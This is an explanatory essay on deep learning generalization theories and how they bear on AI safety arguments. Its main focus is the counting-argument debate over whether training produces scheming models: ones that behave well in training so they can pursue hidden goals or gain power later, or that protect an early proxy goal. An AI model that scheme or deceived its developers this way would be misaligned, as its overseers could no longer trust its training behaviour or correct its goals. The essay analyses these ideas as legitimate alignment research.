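# The theories of deep learning generalization behind AI safety arguments

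## Why training data leave a network's later behavior open

Generalization is what a trained model does with inputs that were not in its training data. A model generalizes whether it handles a new input as its makers hoped or applies a wrong rule to it. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, produces models that generalize well enough to be useful, but researchers still disagree about why. This disagreement matters for AI safety because predictions about what an advanced system will do after training usually rest on some theory of generalization, often an unstated one.

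### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* illustrates this with a network of ten weights. The network takes three numbers and uses six weights to combine them into two weighted sums. A nonlinear step changes any negative sum to zero, and four more weights are used to repeat the procedure and produce two output numbers. Large networks have many such layers and billions of weights, but each setting of the weights still defines one function from inputs to outputs.

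Training is a search for a good setting. Given *n* examples, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, the training loss is the average error of the network's answers:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *f* for the function they produce, and ℓ for the penalty on a single wrong answer. The weights start out random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small random batch of examples and calculates, for every weight, how the loss on that batch would change if the weight rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. SGD moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches thousands or millions of times. The same procedure trains language models, with text as the data and the next fragment of text as the correct answer. In later stages of training,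 a reward score often replaces the loss, and the steps go toward higher reward.

Many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples. A vast number of weight settings can then bring the training loss to zero, and those settings can produce different outputs on inputs outside the training set. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that large language models are often not overparameterized. Training data still leave these models' later behavior open, because no body of text contains every prompt a user might type.

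### Two rules that fit equally well

Developers usually check a model on examples that they held back from training. If they split the data at random, the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Good results on them do not guarantee good results on inputs of a different kind, called out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may correctly label every new photograph of a cow on grass but fail on a cow at the beach.

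Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network passed the test on similar pictures, but it did no better than guessing when location no longer indicated the answer, because it had learned the location rule.

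In an even simpler example that recurs in the safety literature, a network learns to sort blue shapes of one kind, such as squares, from red shapes of another, such as triangles. It is then given red squares and blue triangles.

| Picture | Rule "go by color" | Rule "go by shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square (training) | class A | class A |
| Red triangle (training) | class B | class B |
| Red square (later) | class B | class A |
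| Blue triangle (later) | class A | class B |

A rule based on color and a rule based on shape both have zero training loss, and adding more blue squares and red triangles would not distinguish them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used this example in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and said that the network always learns the color rule.

When several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on one of them, though not always exclusively. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made training sets of simple figures in which color, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on figures that mixed the cues. All three architectures they tried, each trained from ten random starts, relied on color far more than on any other cue. Two relied on it so completely that their accuracy by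 any other cue fell to 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. The third, a ResNet20, also picked up some of the other cues. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested shape against texture. Shape was the correct answer, and texture usually agreed with it. A small vision transformer scored 100% when the two cues matched and 3.8% when they conflicted.

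These are artificial pictures, and the ranking of cues does not fully carry over to natural ones. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) re-examined the widely cited claim that image classifiers rely on texture. The study suppressed one kind of feature at a time instead of forcing a choice between conflicting cues. It found that the standard networks relied mostly on local shape, while networks for remote sensing relied heavily on texture. These results suggest that networks do not all share one fixed preference among cues.

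Whatever settles the matter in a given case, the training labels do not. The general name for it is inductive bias: whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. The architecture contributes to it, and so may the random starting weights and the way SGD moves. A prior is a way of writing such a preference down as a probability distribution over solutions before the training data come in. Bayes' rule shows why it matters so much here. The probability of a rule *h* after seeing data *D* is proportional to how well the rule predicts the data times its prior probability:

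$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose the prior gives the color rule nine times as much weight as the shape rule. Both rules predict the training labels perfectly, so the likelihood is the same for both, and the odds are still nine to one after a million examples. Ordinary SGD does not use an explicit prior. A network's "prior" is a model of what training tends to produce, and the accuracy of that model is an empirical question.

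### Networks that can memorize noise

Inductive bias moved to the center of deep learning theory partly because of one experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so a frog might be labeled a truck. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, yet a network with 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images, reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on test images, roughly what guessing would achieve. With the true labels and the same settings, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fit 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels lengthened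 training only by a small constant factor.

The classical theory explained good generalization by limited capacity. If a class of functions is too small to fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit to the training set is unlikely to be luck, and the model should do about as well on new data of the same kind. Capacity alone cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks generalize, because they could fit even random labels. This remains true if we count only the functions that SGD can reach. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, if those functions formed a simple class, the network would have failed to fit the random labels. Standard precautions against overfitting do not account for the result either. With two of them, randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, the network scored 89.05% on true labels, only a few points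 more than without them.

This finding was a shock in 2016 but is less of one now. Wilson shows that the pattern is not peculiar to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, can fit CIFAR-10 with some of its labels altered, make no training errors, and still do reasonably well on test images. A polynomial of very high order can likewise fit either a clean curve or pure noise if the fitting procedure penalizes the higher terms more. Wilson attributes the pattern to a flexible set of functions combined with a soft preference for simpler ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that something must select among the functions that fit the data perfectly, but they deny that calling the selected function "simple" explains why it does well on new data. They know of no theorem that links an individual function's simplicity to good performance on new data without a further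 assumption about the problem at hand. Their objection seems right, but it does not rule out finding evidence about what the preference actually is.

### Good test scores and later conduct

The random-label experiment bears on why networks do well on new data similar to their training data. The colored shapes illustrate a separate question about which rule or goal a network will follow in situations unlike training. Safety arguments often take a theory that explains good test scores and use it to predict what goals a system will have. That inference needs its own argument, because even the best possible test score doesn't determine how a network will behave in situations unlike training.

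Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy language in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024). They trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings consisting of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt such as *abaa* breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test set, and neither the training loss nor the test loss depends on how the model continues it. On such prompts, the trained model still kept the counts equal in 43.7% of cases, against none before training. The researchers then trained two more models with an additional signal, which taught one model to match the counts on these prompts and discouraged the other from doing so. All three models reached the same minimal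 test loss, but their behavior on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely.

The same paper proves a related result for prompts that are merely very rare. A model can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution of text and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt, even though the true distribution would support that ability. Real language models do have the ability, so inductive bias evidently helps here, though it can also cause problems.

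### Schemers and honest models

Scheming, which some writers call deceptive alignment, means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a system that understands how its training works and performs well specifically to gain power later for itself or other AIs. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Cotra compares developers to an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run the family company and can judge candidates only by how they act in a trial. A candidate who wants to help and one who wants the money may both do excellent work until the trial is over.

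An honest model does the task because doing the task is its goal. A schemer does it because poor work would lead stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to change its goal. If both give the same answer to every training input, they have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the answers. Hubinger concludes that predicting which one training will produce requires asking about inductive bias.

A schemer is harder to detect by testing than a color rule. Swapping the colors shows whether a network relies on color, but a similar out-of-distribution test may not expose a hidden goal, because a schemer that recognizes the test has a reason to pass it. Tools that examine a network's internal workings could provide another kind of evidence, to the extent that they work. Without them, forecasts have to rely on theory.

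This argument depends heavily on the assumption of identical answers, which may fail in either direction. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term goal and its chances of acting on it, which could lower its performance. If so, training itself would select against scheming. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, stresses that reward signals have flaws. Where cheating raises the score, a model that does only what its developers intended will score lower than one that cheats, and training will select against the honest model. Inductive bias decides the outcome only where the scores are nearly tied, and a further argument is needed to show which kind of model it favors. One such argument is that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would not, though Carlsmith is unsure how much follows from this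 count.

### Replacing the theory under an argument

To test how much a safety argument depends on a theory of generalization, one can state the safety claim and identify the premise about generalization that it uses, whether stated or implicit. One can then replace that premise with a rival account and check whether the conclusion changes.

The prediction that a network trained on blue squares and red triangles will sort by color after the colors are swapped assumes that training always favors color over shape. If early experience matters more, a network that first saw shapes in random colors might keep sorting by shape, and the prediction no longer follows. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* provides some evidence for this alternative. When a small image network was first trained on shapes with random textures, its accuracy on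 pictures where shape and texture conflicted rose from 5.6% to 81.2%. However, those early pictures also contained information that texture was unreliable, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The weaker claim that blue squares and red triangles don't determine which rule the network will learn holds under any account of training, because it doesn't assume which rule training favors.

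Five accounts supply most of the premises in arguments about AI safety. They overlap, and more than one could be true.

- Simplicity bias is the view that, among the functions that fit the data, training favors those that are simple by some stated measure.
- The compression account holds that networks generalize because training finds solutions with a short description, which must exploit real regularities in the data to be short.
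- According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains at the start a sparse part, the winning ticket, that could match the whole network's performance if trained alone.
- Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory that measures a solution's effective complexity by how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss.
- Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the order and accidents of training, beyond what the data and the architecture determine.

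## Counting arguments for scheming and the measure they need

The claim that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to work honestly does not appear to depend on any of these five accounts. It rests on a count of possible goals, which one can apparently make without knowing how SGD behaves. Whether that is right matters a good deal, because Carlsmith thinks some version of the count underlies most of the more specific arguments for expecting schemers.

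### One Christ, several Luthers, very many Pascals

Hubinger gave an early version in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants humans to follow the Bible, and three kinds of people do so perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has God's own values. Martin Luther wasn't born with those values, but he cares about doing what the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that belief in God is a prudent bet, follows it because he expects punishment if he doesn't. God stands for the developer, a Christ is a model whose goals copy the developer's, a Luther is a model that aims at whatever the developer wants, and a Pascal is a schemer. Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough for all three models to fully understand what the developer wants.

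Hubinger then counts how many there are of each type. There is only one Christ, because only one set of values is identical to God's. There are several Luthers, because a person could care about any of many equivalent copies and readings of the Bible. There are vastly more Pascals, because anyone who cares about anything in the long term has a reason to avoid punishment. Hubinger infers that specifying some Pascal takes fewer bits than specifying the one Christ, so training is more likely to produce a Pascal. He presents the count as a first pass at measuring simplicity, and much of the later dispute is about whether it can be used that way.

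### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith sets out the argument in steps, using the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within an episode. An episode is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about results.

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It must want gold coins in the episode, or something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
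2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. It may want as many paperclips, staples or happy people as possible over all time. Each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, provided that doing well in training really is a good way to gain power later.
3. In this sense there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

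Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It covers only the models that remain after training has narrowed the field to those with high reward. It improves on a cruder argument, that training will miss good goals because they are rare among all possible goals. The cruder argument leaves out the power of selection, which lets factories build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

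Carlsmith doesn't accept the last step as it stands. The conclusion would follow if SGD were equally likely to select any individual high-reward model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect which one it selects. He compares the problem to guessing where a man named Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, spreading probability evenly over restaurants favors Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who doesn't know his tastes might do better to spread probability evenly over cuisines.

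Carlsmith also gives a numerical reason for doubt, using a made-up ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. This works only if something in training favors the non-schemer, and he suggests that a schemer may perform worse because of its extra reasoning.

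Carlsmith is more convinced by a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters. Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants its developers to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. But he doesn't turn the number of goals into a probability. He calls the argument unprincipled and worries that it may appeal to him partly because the people around him already take scheming seriously. Overall, he estimates a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation, would be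 performing well in substantial part to gain power later.

### A parallel proof that networks must overfit

The best-known attack on both versions is AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It applies the same form of argument to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples without learning the pattern behind them. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function on inputs it has not seen, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on those inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect SGD to select one.

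Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of those sums to each pair, so the number of possible functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training set contained 992 problems. The answers to the other 99,999,008 are unconstrained, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions fit the training data perfectly. A function drawn uniformly at random from that set would get about 0.005% of new problems right on average. Belrose and Pope could not calculate the share of functions that score above 50% because it was too small for the mathematical software they tried. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

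Belrose and Pope argue that the count should include the bad functions because networks can represent them. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training set and badly on other examples. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where chance was 50%. A network trained normally on the same problem scored 98.5%. The bad networks were also close to the normally trained one in weight space, so SGD could have reached something like them, but it did not.

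The overfitting example seriously weakens the strict argument because it shows that SGD can produce one outcome even when a count favors the other by a factor with more than a hundred million digits. It is weaker evidence that scheming is improbable, since it doesn't show which candidate SGD favors when both generalize well. We know the conclusion about overfitting is false because people have tested networks on new problems, and a schemer would pass that kind of test.

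Carlsmith made a similar point in his response to the essay. Suppose that Bob's city has a thousand movie theaters and a hundred golf courses, and someone guesses from those numbers that he spent the afternoon at a movie. If it turns out that he played golf, that is little reason to revise the guess about where he ate. Similarly, Carlsmith argued, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had looked, and being wrong about it need not lower the probability of scheming by much. The analogy seems to me too favorable to the counting argument, since the odds against golf were only ten to one. But Carlsmith is right that the evidence has to connect the two cases. If SGD avoids overfitting because it favors models with some property, the optimist needs to show that schemers lack that property.

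### Indifference and the random chord

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle works for coins and dice, but they point out that people make coins and dice to behave that way. Even for dice, the probabilities depend on how one describes the outcomes. If every final orientation in three dimensions were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. If one instead describes the outcomes of any event only as happening or not happening, the principle gives that event a probability of one half.

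The classic demonstration is Bertrand's paradox, which the essay mentions among the problems for indifference. A chord is a straight line from one point on a circle to another. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. There are at least three reasonable ways to choose the chord at random.

- Choose both ends at random on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc between the two remaining corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
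- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the center, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The midpoint must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method gives equal weight to its own set of possibilities, so we can't choose between them by asking which one weights possibilities equally. The same problem arises with Carlsmith's models, which he divides into three kinds of non-schemer and one kind of schemer. The probability of a schemer is 1/4 if we weight the four kinds equally, 1/2 if we weight "schemer" and "non-schemer" equally, and close to 1 if we weight each goal equally.

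Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid in general. Carlsmith replies that people still seem to need something like it. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there is no other evidence, we can sensibly give each resident a probability of about one in a thousand of being the murderer, even though no fair lottery chose who it would be. This is a fair challenge to rejecting the principle entirely. But a town is already divided into people, one of whom is the murderer, and goals have no comparable unit. "Make paperclips" can count as one goal, or as a million goals that differ in the size of the paperclip.

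Chords and networks also differ in a way that helps both sides. Bertrand's question has no answer because it leaves out how someone chooses the chord. A training run does follow a definite procedure, in which developers draw the starting weights from a known distribution and then run SGD on known data. So there is a fact about how often this procedure would produce a schemer, even if nobody can calculate it.

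### Whether a goal is a separate part of a model

One could defend counting goals while admitting that counting functions fails. Belrose and Pope consider a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. Suppose an advanced model consists of a general planning system and a slot that holds its goal, so that changing the goal redirects the rest of the model. The goal would then explain the behavior. One could spread probability evenly over goals without doing the same for behaviors, and the overfitting parody would no longer parallel the argument about goals.

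They call this picture goal realism and reject it in favor of goal reductionism. On that view, a trained network is a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behavior. They give an engineering reason to expect such networks. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

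They add that even when a system has an explicit internal objective, the system as a whole need not pursue it. A hospital program might ask a language model for many surgical plans, score each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice suits, and pick the plan with the lowest score. If it generated more plans, it would find ones that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators into canceling all surgery. This is a good reason not to infer a system's behavior from one of its components, but it is less clear how much we can learn from one imagined program about a model that has learned to plan flexibly.

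Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain some behavior. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to be in New York and understands that the ticket will get her there. If future models plan in that way, they still have plans even if we call their goals mere descriptions. He also saw little reason to accept Huemer's restriction. He agreed that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a thin sense. His report also concedes that if a model is a tangle of habits formed around short tasks, turning it into a long-term schemer may require rebuilding most of it.

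Reductionism removes one reason for counting goals evenly, but it doesn't solve the problem of predicting what a network will do in new situations. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. They think the question need not have a precise answer, since evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But a frog that snaps at any black dot will also swallow a pellet that someone throws at it. Similarly, we can ask, without mentioning goals, which of two patterns of behavior a network will show in a new situation where they differ.

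### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions fails, but said his own argument was about the algorithms or weight settings that produce them. Many different programs can compute the same function, and a simple function has more of them, because a short program leaves room for extra code that has no effect. For example, there are countless ways to write a program that draws a straight line, even though the line is only one function and there are countless ways of memorizing points.

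For example, suppose every program is a string of exactly 20 bits. The string begins with a rule, and the computer ignores any remaining bits. A rule of *k* bits then appears in 2<sup>20−*k*</sup> strings. Suppose one good rule takes 5 bits, and there are 1,000 overfitting rules of 15 bits each, all of which fit the training data.

| | Different functions | Strings for each | Strings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
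| Good rule, 5 bits | 1 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Overfitting rules, 15 bits | 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 |

A random choice among functions picks an overfitting rule 1,000 times as often as the good one. For the same rules, a random choice among strings picks the good one 50.6% of the time. But if there were 10,000 overfitting rules of the same length, a random choice among strings would still pick one of them almost ten times as often as the good rule. Each extra bit of length halves a rule's share, so the number of overfitting rules must double for each bit by which they are longer to keep the same odds.

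The same reasoning removes the absurdity from the addition example. A program that memorizes 992 sums has to store each one as one of 19,999 possible values. That takes about 14.3 bits per sum, or roughly 14,200 bits for the list. All the programs that begin with this list, whatever they do on other problems, together make up about one in 2<sup>14,200</sup> of the possible strings. A program that can add outweighs the whole group if its rule is shorter than 14,200 bits, which is less than two kilobytes. The enormous number of ways to be wrong on other problems no longer matters, because every one of those programs has to contain the list.

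Hubinger took this to show that a proper count predicts good generalization and can still predict scheming. A program might contain an instruction to do well in training while pursuing whatever goal the next bits describe. Every setting of those bits gives a schemer, whereas an honest program has to use them to specify the intended goal. Whether schemers outnumber honest programs depends on whether their extra planning takes fewer bits than the intended goal, and counting possible goals doesn't show which takes fewer.

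Hubinger's formal version also assumed that only one structure other than a long-term goal would earn enough reward. Another participant pointed out that a model might represent many things closely correlated with reward, and aim at any of them without scheming. Hubinger accepted that his formal version left this out and defended the omission as a deliberate simplification.

Belrose's more basic objection was that SGD doesn't search through programs of different lengths. It adjusts the weights of a network whose size and structure stay fixed, and she saw no reason to think that results about idealized programs carry over. Hubinger answered that the formalism was meant to expose the error in the parody and that one could adapt it to programs of fixed size. In principle, he preferred to count the network's own weight settings.

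Counting in weight space would be more relevant, but it would greatly change the original count. There could no longer be only one Christ, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves a network's function unchanged. A single layer of 100 units has 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1, or about 10<sup>158</sup>, equivalent arrangements. The count would have to establish whether schemers or honest models occupy more of the space. Researchers have measured the shares of weight space that simple functions occupy in small networks, but Hubinger agreed that nobody understands weight space well enough to run the argument there effectively.

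### What the counting adds once the goals have weights

Commenters on the AI Optimists essay later discussed what remains of the argument after this correction. Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thought the parody had exposed something important. He asked why, if networks favor simple functions, anyone should picture a random draw from a huge space of goals rather than expect the simplest goal that fits the training.

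Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same prior. For example, a list of strings such as "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS" is much longer than a list containing only "The goal is HELPFULNESS". The unfinished string "The goal is" is also shorter than the one that names helpfulness, and random bits can complete it. An unspecified goal therefore has the advantage whether one counts the possible endings or compares the length of the text that must be specified. Byrnes added that choosing the single simplest goal would not be reassuring, since there is no reason for that goal to be a good one.

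He also noted that a random network is very unlikely to be capable of long-term deception, so a count over all networks is evidence against schemers. But people who worry about powerful AI already assume a model that can plan and deceive, and under that assumption the rarity of such models no longer counts against scheming. Byrnes did accept that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A prior that penalizes slow programs would therefore favor honesty, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. Davis acknowledged that he had been assuming such a prior and lowered his rating of the essay.

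Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the choice of measure less puzzling. He suggested weighting each goal by its complexity, or by the best available model of what training favors. He thought that under every reasonable measure, most of the total weight would fall on goals that differ from what humans want.

Davis asked what the counting still contributed to the argument. One can infer that a given lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the true figure is within a few percentage points of 60%. The number of wrong answers is irrelevant because the evidence has made nearly all of them improbable. Habryka replied that one can always count and then multiply by the probabilities.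 That is true, but it concedes the main point, because the probabilities then determine the answer and the number of possibilities has no separate effect.

Davis and Habryka were also arguing about a current use of the counting argument. The online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, address why an AI would aim at anything other than what its developers trained it to aim at. The short answer there is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Davis objected that this reasoning would equally rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover. He mentioned a game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal until researchers slightly varied its training. Habryka maintained that the undesirable generalizations still outweigh the desirable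 ones under any prior he could construct. They disagree about the prior, which the quoted answer doesn't specify.

The problem of choosing a measure came up again in May 2026, when a LessWrong post applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. Its author compared choosing a space of goals to choosing a map projection, since Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map. One reader answered that the choice makes little difference, because friendly goals occupy a tiny part of almost any space unless someone builds in very specific information. He suggested considering every possible setting of an enormous network's weights. Some would yield a superintelligence, he said, but hardly any of those would be friendly.

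The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it with biology. Among all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce legs. Legs are common anyway because evolution doesn't sample sequences evenly. The reader's claim about weight settings may well be correct, but it describes networks before training. Training is a strong selection process, and the two sides dispute how it affects goals. The author granted that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers actually train models.

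### Consequences for pessimists and optimists

Getting from the variety of possible goals to a probability of scheming requires a measure, which here is a prior that assigns weights to possible models. The claim that real training follows a given measure is already a theory of generalization. Counting short programs assumes that training favors short descriptions, while counting weight settings assumes that SGD reaches different solutions roughly in proportion to the space they fill. Neither count will predict the outcome well if it depends heavily on chance events early in training. A pessimist can choose any of these positions, but the conclusion is then only as secure as the theory behind it, and the pessimist can't treat scheming as the default that others have to argue against.

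When little else is known, the hazy version of the counting argument is a reason not to dismiss scheming and to test for it, because many different goals would produce the same good conduct in training. But it doesn't help us choose between a probability of 2% and one of 25%.

The failure of the counting argument doesn't by itself make scheming unlikely, because there may be other reasons to expect it. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, and a figure that low needs positive evidence. They argue that scheming may need long chains of reasoning that networks are poorly suited to, and that networks tend toward functions that change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. These are claims about inductive bias, so the optimistic case needs a theory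 of generalization as much as the pessimistic one does.

Some arguments for scheming would also hold even if the counting argument failed. Carlsmith noted in his response that the essay leaves out arguments about the path training takes, including the possibility that a model picks up an ambitious proxy goal early on and later learns to protect it. Those arguments depend partly on how many goals could lead to scheming, but mainly on what SGD does to a goal the model already has.

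## How strong is the evidence that networks favor simple functions?

The most studied candidate for the missing prior is a preference for simple functions. Hubinger assumes such a preference in his count of programs, and Belrose and Pope assume one in part of their case against schemers, but the two arguments use different measures of simplicity.

People often conflate two claims about whether networks favor simple functions. The first is that an untrained network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. This has strong support in the small networks where researchers can check it. The second is that SGD preserves this preference, so that a trained network resembles a random network that happens to fit the training data. This is roughly right in some experiments and clearly inaccurate in others.

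### From random weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the parameter-function map, which takes a setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many weight settings lead to the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Drawing the weights at random, as developers do at the start of training, therefore gives each function *f* a probability *P*(*f*). These probabilities form a prior over functions that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

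Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this probability falls exponentially as functions become more complex. They rely on an earlier result about maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f*. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so the formula uses an approximation, written with a tilde. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but are the same for every function. The constant *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as complexity increases. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, and if *a* is 0.5, halving it takes two extra bits. The constant *b* raises or lowers the limit for all functions together.

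The limit exists because a common output is easy to specify. Someone who knows the map can calculate every function's probability and assign shorter code words to more common functions. An efficient code uses about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*f*)) bits for *f*. A function that comes up once in 1,024 draws therefore needs only about ten bits beyond a description of the map, so it can't be much more complex than the map. The argument is informative when the map's description is short compared with the function's. Large networks can meet this condition, since a few lines of code can specify an architecture with billions of weights.

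The formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. A map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it, so the formula alone doesn't show that networks are biased toward simple functions. Randomly drawn functions usually have probabilities close to the limit, but a particular simple function may have a probability far below it.

### Experiments with seven-bit inputs

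Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for the bias in a network small enough to sample many times. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and passes them through two layers of 40 units to produce a single 0 or 1. Listing the outputs for all 128 possible combinations of inputs in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string that completely describes the function. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them.

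They used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from the methods behind common file compressors, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It is roughly a count of the new patterns that appear as a string is read from left to right. A string of 128 zeros or an alternating string scores low, while a string of coin flips scores high.

In samples of up to ten billion random draws of the weights, the functions that came up often all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A standard curve with no adjustable parameters matched the frequencies closely, and it implies that the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws. If every function were equally likely, each would come up about three times in 10<sup>39</sup> draws. Drawing the weights from other distributions gave nearly the same result. Functions that were more complex by other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for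 the function, also tended to have low probability.

This is better evidence for the bias than the formula, which guarantees little at this scale because describing the network's architecture probably takes more than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a convolutional network, the usual type for images, by drawing random weights and recording how the network labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Simple labelings were again more probable, though here they measured simplicity by the share of images for which a small change to the image would change the label.

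None of this shows that the bias makes trained networks generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by weakening the bias. They used a network of ten layers with 40 units each and a smooth S-shaped function, tanh. With tanh, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions. The preference hardly changes with ReLU, the function most networks use, which turns negative sums into zero.

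They trained strongly and weakly biased versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts each, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a uniform draw from those functions does no better than chance on the test inputs. The strongly biased network generalized much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

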